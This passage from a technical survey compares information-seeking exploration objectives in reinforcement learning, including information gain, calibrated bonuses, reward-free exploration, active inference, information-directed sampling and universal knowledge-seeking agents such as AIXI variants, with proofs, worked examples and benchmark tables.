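| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.757 |

The absolute reward for a single update cannot exceed 2, even if the agent goes from near-total ignorance to certainty. But the agent earns 1 each time it rules out half of the remaining worlds, so three such steps earn more than one large update. Under both the absolute and Hellinger rewards, learning in stages earns more for any discount factor from 0.9 to 1, even though an agent that learns this way never learns the fourth bit.

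Information gain avoids this because, by the chain rule, splitting the same evidence into more steps cannot raise its expected total. The same is true of the Brier reward, whose expected total is the expected rise in the sum of squared probabilities from the first belief to the last. In the alarm environment, however, inspection earns a higher total under the absolute and Hellinger rewards even over an unlimited future, where information gain and the Brier reward give both policies the same total. So none of the four selects the better policy in both examples when the future is unlimited and undiscounted.

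### When more learning always means more bits

Viteri and colleagues prove that the indifference in the alarm environment cannot occur if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the prior gives every world a positive probability. Under these conditions, a policy that strictly dominates another has a strictly higher total expected information gain over an unlimited future. An agent that maximises this total therefore never chooses a dominated policy. If some policies can imitate all the others, the agent chooses one of those policies.

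The proof shows that if one policy can imitate another and gains only slightly more bits, the other must have almost as much evidence. Suppose π can imitate ρ, and π's total is finite and D bits higher than ρ's. Then ρ can imitate π with an error, averaged over the prior, of at most √(D ln 2 / 2). For a difference of 0.01 bits, this bound is about 0.06. If the totals are equal, the average error can be made as small as one likes.

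If there are finitely many worlds and each has positive prior probability, a small average error guarantees a small error in every world. The error in any world is at most the average error divided by a, the prior probability of the least likely world. With a = 0.01, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.1 in any world. A world with zero prior probability doesn't affect the average, so the agent could learn nothing about it without losing any expected bits. In the alarm environment every world has positive probability, but there are infinitely many worlds, so their probabilities have no positive lower bound. The average error can therefore approach zero even though, at every point, the error is still ½ in some world.

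An infinite set of worlds is also safe if every sequence of worlds in it has a subsequence approaching a world in the set, and if the prior gives each world positive probability and has finite entropy. The alarm environment fails the first condition. Worlds with later and later alarms approach one in which the alarm never rings despite a report that it will, and the set contains no such world.

With finitely many actions and observations, if π imitates ρ almost perfectly over a fixed number of steps, it gains nearly the same number of bits as ρ. The proof relies on this because π may imitate ρ only approximately at any finite time.

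The total must also be undiscounted. Suppose one passage immediately reveals a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while another reveals both that bit and a second such bit after ten steps. The second passage reveals more, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it counts for only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 bits, against 1 bit for the first. An agent may have good reason to want information early, but discounting can leave it with less information in total.

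The theorem also covers other measures of the final belief, including the Brier total, as long as they are continuous and strictly convex. Strict convexity means that the measure rises on average whenever an observation might change the belief. The value of information for a single task is not strictly convex, so an observation can add bits but no value, as the second free visit to door 3 did.

All of this applies only to pairs of policies that the criterion can rank. If neither policy can imitate the other, the one that gains more bits has learned more when measured using the prior and the logarithm, but another measure may reverse their order.

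For any set of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score that rises with every strict improvement. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of the errors that remain when the policy's history is used to imitate each of an infinite list of experiments. The designer must choose the weights, which set priorities among the experiments. Viteri and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can compute such a score to any desired accuracy for every computable policy, even with only two worlds. For example, a policy might run a given program in the background and reveal an unknown bit only if the program halts. Computing the policy's score would determine whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

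### The study of 22 sets of worlds

Viteri and colleagues also tested whether aiming directly for low imitation error gives better results over a few steps. They used 22 sets of four or eight worlds, with two actions and two possible observations. Some had noisy sensors, delayed observations or irreversible choices, and others had randomly generated dynamics. The planners were given how each world would respond, but not which world was true.

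For each set, the researchers compared six three-step policies. Three of them each maximised one quantity, which was information gain, the Brier reward or a count bonus. Two more considered the errors in imitating all 128 deterministic three-step plans, with one minimising the average error and the other the largest. The sixth acted at random. The researchers then used only the three-step history each policy produced to imitate 32,768 four-step plans, and measured the largest error.

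The policy with the lowest average error did better than the Brier policy in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. The researchers then minimised the largest error instead, while requiring at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policy earned. This policy did better than the average-error policy in 15 sets, tied in one and did worse in six. In 21 of these 22 pairs, neither policy could imitate the other exactly, so the scores reflect different compromises between kinds of evidence.

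The advantage also depended on the number of steps. The researchers kept the six three-step policies for each set as targets and planned new policies with longer histories. The table shows the number of sets, out of 22, in which each method could imitate all six targets with an error of at most 0.02.

| What the planner optimised | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
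| Brier reward | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Average imitation error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Largest imitation error | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

At four steps, the information-gain and Brier policies did slightly better than the two policies that targeted imitation error. At five steps, they did clearly worse. With a stricter tolerance of 0.01, however, the Brier and average-error policies tied at nine sets each.

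A policy can have a large imitation error even when its objective does not conflict with broader learning. In four of the sets, the researchers examined 34 cases where an information-gain or Brier policy had failed to imitate a target. In 12, another policy could imitate the target with no measurable loss of reward, so the planner had picked a less useful policy among policies with nearly equal reward. In the other 22, imitating the target required some loss of reward, which in one case was 0.47 per cent of the maximum Brier reward.

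Viteri and colleagues say that these results do not show that any objective is better in general. They designed the analysis after looking at the 22 cases, and did not give the methods equal computing time. In an earlier benchmark with ten sets of worlds and a different measure of success, an objective based on imitation error tied with the Brier reward five times and lost to it five times. It also failed their preset test for a broad benefit. Both studies used exact planning with known response rules, so neither shows how these objectives compare for an agent that has to learn its model from experience.

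## What exploring for information does to the reward earned

An agent that explores to gain information gives up task reward, at least for a while. Whether it makes up the loss depends on when it learns its task. Information gain is a poor objective when the agent knows the task from the start, and a more useful one when it receives the task only after exploring or faces a series of tasks chosen in response to the data it has collected.

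### A bonus that fades too fast

Suppose the task is known and never changes. A common way to combine the two aims is to add a bonus for information, so that the agent takes the action with the highest

estimated value + λ × expected information gain

where λ is the price of a bit in units of reward. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove that for every fixed λ there is an environment in which this agent's expected regret grows linearly. On average, it goes on losing a fixed amount of reward per episode, however long it continues.

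The hall shows how this happens. Suppose the blue room gives a reward of 1, a bit is worth 1, and the agent already knows that door 1 leads to the red room. Door 2 is worth ½ per trip and has nothing to teach. Door 3 in fact leads to the blue room 70 per cent of the time, but the agent starts with the uniform belief about it. If its first visits to door 3 all end in the red room, its scores for that door are:

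| Red rooms seen so far | Estimated reward | Expected gain in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.279 | 0.779 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.197 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.400 |

After two red rooms, door 2 has the higher score. The agent learns nothing about door 3 from trips through door 2, so the scores stay the same and it never returns to door 3. There is a 9 per cent chance of this, and the agent then earns 0.2 less reward per trip for ever.

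A higher price per bit makes the accident rarer. At λ = 10, an unbroken run of red rooms would have to last 13 visits before the agent gave up. But if door 3 led to the blue room only slightly more than half the time, the agent would need far more visits to see that it was better, and by then the bonus would have faded. The two relevant quantities shrink at different rates:

| Visits to a door that is close to a fair coin | Typical error in the estimated chance of blue | Expected gain of the next visit, in bits | Square root of that gain |
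|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00007 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0000007 | 0.00085 |

Kandemir and Çelikok prove more generally that a bonus for information gain can eventually become too small to make up for an underestimate of an action's value. With constant probability, the estimate after N tries is too low by an amount proportional to 1/√N, while the bonus shrinks as 1/N. In their example with four states and two actions, the agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of trying the best action no more than N* times in total. N* grows as λ², where λ is the value placed on a bit of information, so making λ ten times as large gives the agent up to a hundred times as many tries but doesn't prevent the failure. For regret to grow only as √K over K episodes, λ would have to grow at least as fast as √K, unless the agent started with an extremely optimistic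 prior.

These are worst-case results, with the environment chosen to exploit the agent's weakness. In the hall, with the doors fixed, a designer could make the failure as unlikely as they liked by raising λ. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had already shown in 2009 that bonuses shrinking faster than 1/√N can fail in this way, and that an agent with a 1/N bonus soon acts nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal agent. The two findings are compatible because a Bayes-optimal agent may also settle for the worse door. A designer who trusts the prior can accept that outcome, but a guarantee for every environment requires a bonus that shrinks more slowly.

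### The square root and what it still costs

The repair relies on Pinsker's inequality. If two predictions of the next state differ by a KL divergence of d nats, then the average of any quantity with range R, such as reward, differs between them by at most R√(d/2). Kandemir and Çelikok similarly prove that, for Dirichlet beliefs, the variance of the agent's estimate of the next state's value is at most ½R² times the expected information gain in nats. Before the first visit to door 3, that variance is 0.083 and the limit is 0.097.

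Their calibrated bonus is, apart from a smaller term that shrinks as 1/n,

2R √(ℓ × expected information gain)

where ℓ is a logarithmic factor that is larger when the designer wants a smaller chance of failure. With ℓ = 3, the bonus at door 3 after two red rooms is about 1.12, compared with 0.150 before, and the agent tries again. In effect, the price of a bit now rises as √n. Regret then grows as √T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

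The bonus should be the square root of the information gain. If the gain is raised to any power between one half and 1, the agent can still suffer the same linear regret. With a power below one half, the bonus lasts too long and the agent keeps trying actions it should have dropped. If the bonus is the fourth root of the gain, for example, regret can grow at least as fast as K^¾.

Even the calibrated agent has a weaker guarantee than one whose bonus is fitted to the task. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of √Γ, where Γ is the greatest number of next states that any one action can lead to, because bits measure uncertainty about the whole distribution over next states, while a single task depends only on an average over them. For example, one door might lead to any of 64 rooms and another to either of two. After the same large number of visits to each, another visit to the first yields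 about 63 times as many bits, so its bonus is about eight times as large. The agent would have to visit the first door about 63 times as often as the second to make the bonuses equal, although for one fixed task it needs to estimate only a single number at each door.

Kandemir and Çelikok conclude that, for a fixed task, calibrated information gain has no better guarantee than a bonus based on visit counts. But the extra factor appears in an upper bound on regret, so the agent's true regret may be lower.

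### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that comes from neuroscience, builds a bonus of this kind into its basic objective, the expected free energy. In the version that Kandemir and Çelikok analyse, the agent prefers actions with a high total of

β × expected reward + information about the hidden state + information about the transition function

where β is called the precision. Dividing by β shows that a nat is worth 1/β in reward. The theory does not specify a value for β, and for a greedy agent that adds only the last term, no fixed value avoids linear regret.

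The middle term causes another problem, because it rewards surprisal when the agent can see its state. The information that an observation carries about the state is then the entropy of the predicted next state. Suppose the red room gives a reward of 1. Door 4 always leads there and has zero entropy, so it scores β. Door 2 leads there half the time and has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so it scores β/2 + 0.693. With β below about 1.39, the agent prefers door 2 on every trip, even if it knows the transition function perfectly. Raising β makes noise less attractive, but it also gives information about the transition function less weight relative to reward.

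Active inference agents usually also choose their actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. At a fixed β, every action keeps some minimum probability, so the agent never stops making mistakes, which is enough by itself to make its regret grow linearly.

Kandemir and Çelikok find a related failure when the agent groups detailed observations into a few abstract states and explores to learn which observations each abstract state produces. The agent can choose a worse action because that action yields many distinct observations. In their example, the agent already knows the grouping, the transitions between abstract states and the rewards, so nothing it learns this way can improve its choices. Its regret grows linearly with the number of episodes K if there are at least 2K + 2 possible observations.

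### Tests of information bonuses

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, combine uncertainty with reward in a different way. Their agent maximises

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × U

where U is a scaled sum of the square roots of its learnable uncertainty about transitions and about rewards, and P is U divided by its maximum. When the agent knows little, it mostly ignores its unreliable reward estimates, and as it learns, it shifts its attention to reward. Ma and Lee prove that its regret is close to the best possible over long runs, for a class of priors that includes the Dirichlet, without the factor of √Γ.

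The agent was tested on two small standard problems, Chain and Loop. Chain has five states and unreliable actions, and its main reward is at the far end. Loop has two deterministic loops, one yielding twice the reward of the other. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Lee's mixture | 3,473 | 395 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 3,462 | Not reported |
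| Bonus of about 1/n | 3,430 | 386 |
| Acts on one model drawn from its belief | 3,158 | 377 |
| No bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

Having a bonus mattered far more than its exact rate of decline. The 1/n bonus, which can lead to linear regret, did only 1 to 2 per cent worse than the mixture. This is consistent with the theory, since both problems are small and the runs were short. The bonus version of 1/n was also given the rewards in advance, which was an advantage.

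Ma and Lee also tried measuring uncertainty by mutual information instead of variance, in a longer chain with a smaller reward at one end, a larger one at the other and a penalty for every move. This version had the highest overall success rate but took slightly more steps. The method still depends on the prior. Ma and Lee construct a problem with two slot machines in which a confident but wrong prior keeps the agent on the worse machine indefinitely.

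Caron and colleagues add the expected information gain to the reward without taking a square root. They prove that as the bonus fades, a policy's value with the bonus approaches its value from the task reward alone. This does not guarantee that the agent finds the best policy, because the agent that has given up on door 3 collects no more data there, and its bonus for that door remains too small to make it return.

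Their experiments suggest that the benefit of an information bonus depends on planning. In Mountain Car with constant noise, the average return was −425 for an agent that planned ahead with the bonus, and −1,000, the worst possible result, for one that received the bonus only for transitions it had already made. In mazes with a single reward at the goal, planning without the bonus did not help much either. Of four agents controlling a simulated four-legged robot, only the one that combined planning with the bonus reached the goal in both open mazes. However, the researchers added a steady reward in those mazes to encourage walking, so the agents did not have to find the goal through curiosity alone.

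### When the task comes after exploration

If the agent receives its task only after it has finished exploring, it cannot lose reward by exploring too much. What counts is how long it has to explore before it can do well on whatever task it gets. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first nearly optimal answer for environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each step's reward is between 0 and 1. After a number of episodes of order

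H⁵S²A / ε²

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, their agent can find a policy for any reward function whose expected return is within ε of the best. One set of data is enough for any number of tasks, even tasks chosen after someone has looked at the agent's earlier answers.

The method explores without computing information gain. For every state and every step of the episode, the agent gives itself an artificial reward for being in that state at that step, and uses a standard algorithm to find policies that get there. It then follows policies chosen at random from these, counts the transitions, and plans with the probabilities estimated from the counts. It can ignore any state that every policy reaches with probability below ε/(2SH²), because such states contribute almost nothing to any return. Information gain has no such threshold, so once the agent has reached a room that it can enter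 only once in a million episodes, a bit learned there counts as much as any other.

Jin and colleagues also proved that every method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. For a single reward function known in advance, H²SA/ε² is enough, so preparing for every possible reward function multiplies the amount of exploration by S. Their proof uses actions that lead to one of many final states with nearly equal probabilities. If the agent knows the rewards in those states, it only has to estimate the average reward for each action. If the rewards could be anything, it has to learn each action's distribution over final states, which requires a number of bits proportional to the number of those states.

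Later methods reduced the factor H⁵ to H⁴ and then, in 2021, to H³ for the case where transition probabilities may change from one step of the episode to the next (Ridel and Cohen, 2026, *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*). Ridel and Cohen prove that H³S²A/ε² is the best possible rate in this case, so the extra factor of S is unavoidable if the agent must be ready for every reward function.

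If the task will come from a moderately sized list fixed in advance, exploring before the task is known takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, the same as for one known task. A 2024 method by Gen Li and colleagues achieved this rate only for extremely small ε, because its bound had a second term of order H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε. Ridel and Cohen reduce that term to H⁴S²A/ε. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term dominates once ε is below about 0.01. Under the earlier bound, ε had to be below about one billionth.

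Ignoring factors of H, learning each task from scratch takes about SA/ε² episodes, while reward-free exploration takes about S²A/ε² episodes however many tasks follow. If the tasks can't be listed in advance, exploring first therefore uses fewer episodes when there will be more than about S of them.

A separate exploration phase is less attractive if reward counts from the start. Suppose an agent has K episodes and a single task, and explores for C/ε² of them, losing up to H in each. It then loses up to ε in each remaining episode. Its total loss is at most HC/ε² + Kε, and this bound is smallest when ε is proportional to K^(−⅓), which makes it of order K^⅔. An agent that explores while earning reward can keep the loss to order √K. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000 over a million episodes.

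### Running, flipping and the ant maze

In 2019, Shyam and colleagues tested whether data collected only to gain information would be useful for later tasks. Their simulated Half Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, explored without any task reward. They then used the models learned from this exploration to train one policy for running forward and another for flipping.

The value of seeking information depended on the task. Random actions gave the robot enough data to learn to run, because they happened to produce the movements it needed. They did not produce the movements for flipping, so that task required directed exploration. Agents that planned to reach uncertain transitions learned to flip faster and better than those that only responded to past surprises. An agent rewarded for prediction error did poorly, which Shyam and colleagues attribute to the noise they had added to the robot's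 movements.

Shyam and colleagues' agent explored further in the ant maze than the other agents, but no method produced a model good enough to plan a task, even with larger networks and longer training. Coverage of the maze was therefore a poor measure of how useful the model would be. Shyam and colleagues attribute the failure partly to errors that build up over long plans. A neural network can make small errors at each step even when it has data from every part of a maze. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues does not help here, because it relies on counting transitions between a limited number of states.

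### Tasks chosen from the agent's own data

The calibrated bonus has an advantage when tasks keep changing in response to what the agent has seen. An agent that has gone 10,000 times through a door leading to 100 equally likely rooms will, by chance, have seen some rooms more often than expected and others less often. If a task fixed in advance rewards half of the rooms, most of these errors cancel, and the estimated reward is typically off by about 0.005. If someone instead looks at the data and rewards exactly the rooms that came up too rarely, the errors add up, and the agent underestimates the reward by about 0.04.

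A bonus fitted to one value function allows for an error of the first size. Bayes-UCBVI, which Kandemir and Çelikok use for comparison, optimistically estimates the value of the state that follows each action, using the upper end of the agent's belief about that value. The estimate is reliable for any task fixed beforehand. But Kandemir and Çelikok prove that when the tasks depend on the data, the method can abandon the best action and incur regret of order at least K/ln K, which is nearly linear.

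Information gain does not depend on the task, and Pinsker's inequality limits the error for every set of payments at once. In the example with 100 rooms, the next visit has an expected gain of about 0.0049 nats, which gives a bound of √(0.0049 / 2), or about 0.05. This is enough to cover the error of 0.04, so the wide bonus protects the agent here, although it was wasteful for a fixed task.

Kandemir and Çelikok measure the price of this protection in a family of environments in which an adversary chooses each episode's task and start state. With S states and enough episodes, regret grows as follows, up to constants and logarithms:

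| Situation | Regret over K episodes | With S = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fixed in advance | √S × √K | 100 √K |
| Tasks chosen from the data, best possible agent | S^¾ × √K | 1,000 √K |
| Tasks chosen from the data, best agent that does not learn from past tasks | S × √K | 10,000 √K |

The calibrated agent, starting from a uniform prior, matches the last row. An agent can do better by treating the tasks as evidence, since an adversary that knows the transition function reveals something about it with each task it chooses. Active inference cannot do this because it treats its goals as fixed preferences.

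An agent that sets its own goals according to what it has experienced is in a similar position to one facing an adversary that reads its data. The advantage is narrower than it may sound, because confidence sets that cover the whole distribution over next states, which learning theorists have used since at least 2010, give the same protection without using information gain. Kandemir and Çelikok also gave the calibrated agent a different prior from Bayes-UCBVI's, so the two agents differed in more than their bonuses.

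### Information about the optimal trajectory

When the task is known, an agent can avoid gathering useless information by counting only the bits that bear on the task. In 2022, Mehta, Char and colleagues, in *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, proposed an agent that seeks information about τ*, the trajectory it would follow if it knew the environment. The 64-room door then has no value, because no optimal trajectory for the blue task would use it.

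The agent first draws several possible transition functions from its belief and plans the best trajectory for each one. These trajectories represent its uncertainty about τ*. Computing the entropy of a whole trajectory is difficult, so Mehta and colleagues use the symmetry of mutual information and measure how much knowing τ* would improve the agent's prediction of what it is about to see:

I(τ*; O) = H(O) − average of H(O | τ*)

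where O is the full set of next states along a planned exploration path. To compute the last term, the agent adds each sampled optimal trajectory to its data, as if it had really observed it, and predicts again. Because the formula treats all the next states together, it does not count the same information twice. The agent takes the first action of the best path, observes the result and replans. When exploration ends, it simply maximises reward.

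The researchers counted the transitions each method needed before it performed as well as a planner that knew the true dynamics. The table gives medians over five runs.

| Task | Information about τ* | Same, but summed step by step | Uncertainty about the dynamics | Reward only | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 21 | 36 | 36 | 46 | 800 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 131 | 141 | 161 | 201 | Over 2,500 |
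| Plasma control, one quantity | 46 | 76 | 276 | 76 | 300 |
| Plasma control, two quantities | 201 | Over 500 | Over 500 | Over 500 | Over 2,000 |
| Moving a robot arm to a target | 251 | Over 400 | Over 1,000 | 751 | Over 5,000 |

The first four methods used the same model and planner, so their results are directly comparable. The active inference method came from a separate published system, and its larger numbers may partly reflect a different kind of model. Reducing uncertainty about the dynamics worked better than pursuing reward alone in the two swing-up tasks, but worse in the robot arm task and the simpler plasma task. An agent that gathers information unrelated to its task can therefore do worse than one that doesn't seek information.

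The agent seeking information about τ* also had the most accurate model in the situations that arose while it performed the task, but not on points drawn at random from the whole environment. It had learned more about the part of the environment it needed for the task, so its advantage could disappear if the task changed.

This objective can still favour information that doesn't help the agent earn more reward. Suppose the best door always leads to the same room, but the agent doesn't know which of two rooms it is, and both give a reward of 1. The agent already knows which door to choose, yet a visit would yield 1 bit about the optimal trajectory. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to solve many sampled environments. It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that works best with few dimensions, and the largest problems in these tests had ten state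 dimensions and two action dimensions.

### The price of a bit in lost reward

The objectives so far either ignore the reward lost by exploring or need a designer to set an exchange rate. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy's information-directed sampling, published in its full form in 2018, derives the rate from the problem. For each action, the agent computes the information ratio:

Γ = (expected regret of the action)² / (expected information gain about which action is best)

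The agent then chooses the action, or the random mixture of actions, with the lowest ratio. A low ratio means the agent gives up little reward relative to what it learns about the best action.

These are the values in the hall at the start, if blue gives a reward of 1. An agent that knew the transition function would earn 0.8125 per trip on average, so a door with an expected reward of ½ has an expected regret of 0.3125.

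| Door | Expected regret | Bits about which door is best | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3125 | 1 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0 | Infinite |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.094 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 0 | Infinite |
| The 64-room door | 0.8125 | 0 | Infinite |

The agent goes through door 1. The ratio must count only information about the best action. If it counted all information about the transition function, a version of the 64-room door with 256 possible rooms would yield 8 bits, for a ratio of 0.083, and the agent would choose it over door 1.

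The regret is squared for the same reason that the calibrated bonus has a square root. If Γ is an upper limit on the ratio at every step, then the expected regret of a step that yields g bits is at most √(Γg). Adding this up over T steps and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

total expected regret ≤ √(Γ × T × total bits gained about the best action)

By the chain rule, the total number of bits the agent gains cannot exceed its initial uncertainty about which action is best, which is 1.5 bits in the hall, so it can't keep giving up reward for information indefinitely. Russo and Van Roy proved that when an agent chooses among A independent options with rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is at most A/2 per nat. For the four doors and 10,000 trips, expected regret is therefore at most about 144, compared with 3,125 for an agent that always used door 2.

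This guarantee is an average over the prior, so it does not cover an agent whose prior is confident and wrong. The ratio is harder to compute in a general MDP than in the hall, because an action's regret and the information it yields both depend on what the agent does afterwards. The agent therefore has to compare whole policies instead of single actions.

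## Agents whose only goal is knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. An agent that seeks reward eventually has to decide that it knows enough, but this one never does because it has no reward to collect.

The agent also starts with far more to learn than the transition function of an MDP, because it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. These include environments that depend on the whole history and ones that a single action changes permanently. Its prior favours simple environments by giving each candidate θ a weight of 2^(−K(θ)), where K(θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes θ. An environment that needs ten more bits therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward maximiser,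 uses the same prior.

### Two ways to value knowledge

Orseau's original agent seeks observations that it finds improbable. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced this aim with information gain. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, set out both objectives for an agent with a finite lifetime. Let h be the history so far and x the full sequence of observations that the agent will make under policy π before its lifetime ends. The entropy-seeking value is

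V_H(π) = −Σ_x p(x | h, π) log₂ p(x | h, π)

and the information-seeking value is

V_I(π) = Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_x p(x | θ, h, π) log₂ [p(x | θ, h, π) / p(x | h, π)]

where b is the agent's current belief. By the chain rule, V_I is the total of the gains the agent expects from its remaining steps. V_H also includes the noise it expects to meet, as expected surprisal does for a single step. In the hall with four doors, an agent with ten trips left would value three plans as follows, in bits:

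| Plan | Entropy-seeking value | Information-seeking value |
|---|---|---|
| Door 2 ten times | 10 | 0 |
| Door 1 once, then door 2 nine times | 10 | 1 |
| Door 1 once, then door 3 nine times | 8.66 | 2.17 |

The entropy seeker ranks the most instructive plan last, because door 3 becomes slightly more predictable with each visit and door 2 never does. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau conceded that the 2011 agent could become addicted to noise and watch a detuned television forever. The two objectives are the same if every candidate environment is deterministic.

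*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compares two versions of the 2011 agent. The "Shannon" version scores −log p for an observation with predicted probability p, which gives V_H. The "square" version scores −p. Going from 64 to 4,096 equally likely outcomes doubles the Shannon agent's expected score from 6 bits to 12, but raises the square agent's by less than 0.016. The Shannon agent is therefore much more strongly attracted to very rare events, but a rich enough source of noise can trap either agent.

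Even without noise, the entropy seeker can choose a useless action, because some programs stop producing output and the universal prior's predictions can then add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely environments. One action yields an observation a tenth of the time, and that observation identifies the environment. The other yields an observation half the time, but it is always the same one. Otherwise the environment ends. The entropy seeker assigns a value of 0.432 to the informative action and 0.5 to the useless one, so it picks the useless one.

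Leike and Hutter solve this by rescaling the predictions to add up to 1, which changes the scores to 1 and 0. But the agent then plans as if the environment will continue, even though its preferred action ends the environment nine times in ten. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead examines treating the missing probability as a chance of death.

### What the agent is sure to learn

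With the universal prior, any Bayesian agent eventually learns the value of its own policy, but it may never learn what its other actions would have done. According to Leike and Hutter, both knowledge seekers do better in deterministic computable environments, where they are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of their policy, measured by their own objective, converges to the best possible value. Orseau and colleagues also prove that the information seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, even in stochastic environments.

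The reason is easiest to see when the prior has finite entropy. The agent cannot expect to gain more bits over its whole life than that entropy. If candidates with substantial weight kept predicting different results for an available action, that action would remain informative and the agent would take it. Because the total expected gain is limited, these differences must fade.

These results assume that the true environment is among the candidates with positive weight, and that the agent can compute its belief exactly. They also do not guarantee that the agent will identify the environment. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which the agent cannot rule out before then, whatever it does.

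If the agent's lifetime is infinite, the values may not converge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) lists two remedies, discounting and a prior with finite entropy. Discounting works for both entropy seeking and information gain, but a finite-entropy prior works only for information gain, because door 2 gives the entropy seeker one bit per trip forever. The universal prior has infinite entropy, so a designer who wants to avoid discounting has to penalise long programs more heavily, for instance with weights proportional to 2^(−2K).

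Whether the agent explores also depends on how its lifetime is defined. One version values only the knowledge it will have m steps from now, and this deadline moves forward with every step. Suppose a hall has only doors 1 and 4. The agent would have the same knowledge at the deadline whether it tried door 1 now or later, so the two plans tie. If it breaks ties in favour of door 4, it can put off door 1 on every trip and never learn where it leads. Discounting removes the tie, and a fixed final date eventually forces the agent to try door 1.

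### How far a computer could approximate it

No computer can run these agents exactly, because no program can compute K(θ) for every environment. Leike and Hutter study how far the agents are from being computable. They call a function limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer so that it converges to the right one, although it may never be possible to determine how close the current answer is.

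For finite lifetimes, they prove that both knowledge seekers have limit-computable policies whose value is within any chosen margin ε of the best. For exactly optimal policies, they show only that a limit computation suffices if it can also consult a halting oracle, which reveals whether any given program will ever stop. They expect that nobody can improve on this bound. Allowing a margin makes the problem easier because finding the exact optimum may require deciding whether two actions have equal values, and ever closer approximations may never settle that.

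AIXI's nearly optimal policies are also limit computable, so by this measure a knowledge-seeking policy is no harder to compute than a reward-seeking one. But a limit-computable policy may still take impractically long to produce a useful answer.

### Why AIXI may stop exploring

Like any Bayes-optimal agent, AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to raise its return. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that this can lead to suboptimal behaviour and extended the result to any fixed prior. In Aslanides's version, there is an environment in which AIXI's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, eventually stays ½ below the best possible value.

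*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a more extreme example of dependence on the prior. The construction starts with any computable policy, however foolish, and adds a copy of every environment. Each copy behaves the same as the original while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The prior puts nearly all its weight on the copies. While the agent follows the policy, its observations fit each environment and its copy equally well, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight between them. The agent will depart from the policy only if it expects very little reward from following it.

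Suppose the policy is to use door 2 on every trip, the blue room gives a reward of 1, and the copies have 99 per cent of the weight. Door 2 is worth ½ per trip. Any other door is worth at most 0.01 on average, so AIXI uses door 2 for ever, and its experience there never corrects its belief. In a similar demonstration by Aslanides, AIXI is 99 per cent sure that the squares around it are traps, so it never tries one, although they are harmless.

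An information seeker with the same prior that stops AIXI from exploring would leave door 2. It would learn nothing by staying, but would expect to gain at least 0.081 bits by finding out whether the punishment is real. If the punishment were real, however, testing it would prevent the agent from making any later discoveries.

### Reward seekers that explore for information

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, combines an information-seeking agent with AIXI. At each step it calculates how many bits the best information-seeking policy is expected to gain within its effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the discounted future remains. If the expected gain exceeds ε, it follows that policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold ε shrinks towards zero over time.

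In the hall, an agent that values each bit at a fixed amount of reward could abandon door 3 after two unlucky red rooms, even though another visit had an expected gain of 0.150 bits. BayesExp would return to door 3 by the time ε fell below 0.150. It compares the available information with a falling threshold rather than with the reward from door 2, so a high reward there cannot permanently stop it from returning.

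The share of time the agent spends exploring still goes to zero if ε falls slowly enough, even though exploration phases become longer and start for smaller gains as ε shrinks. Early on, however, exploration may take up much of the agent's time. If the prior has an entropy of 20 bits and ε is still at least 0.01, the agent can expect at most 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 exploration phases. With a discount factor of 0.99, each phase lasts at most 459 steps, for a total of up to 918,000 steps.

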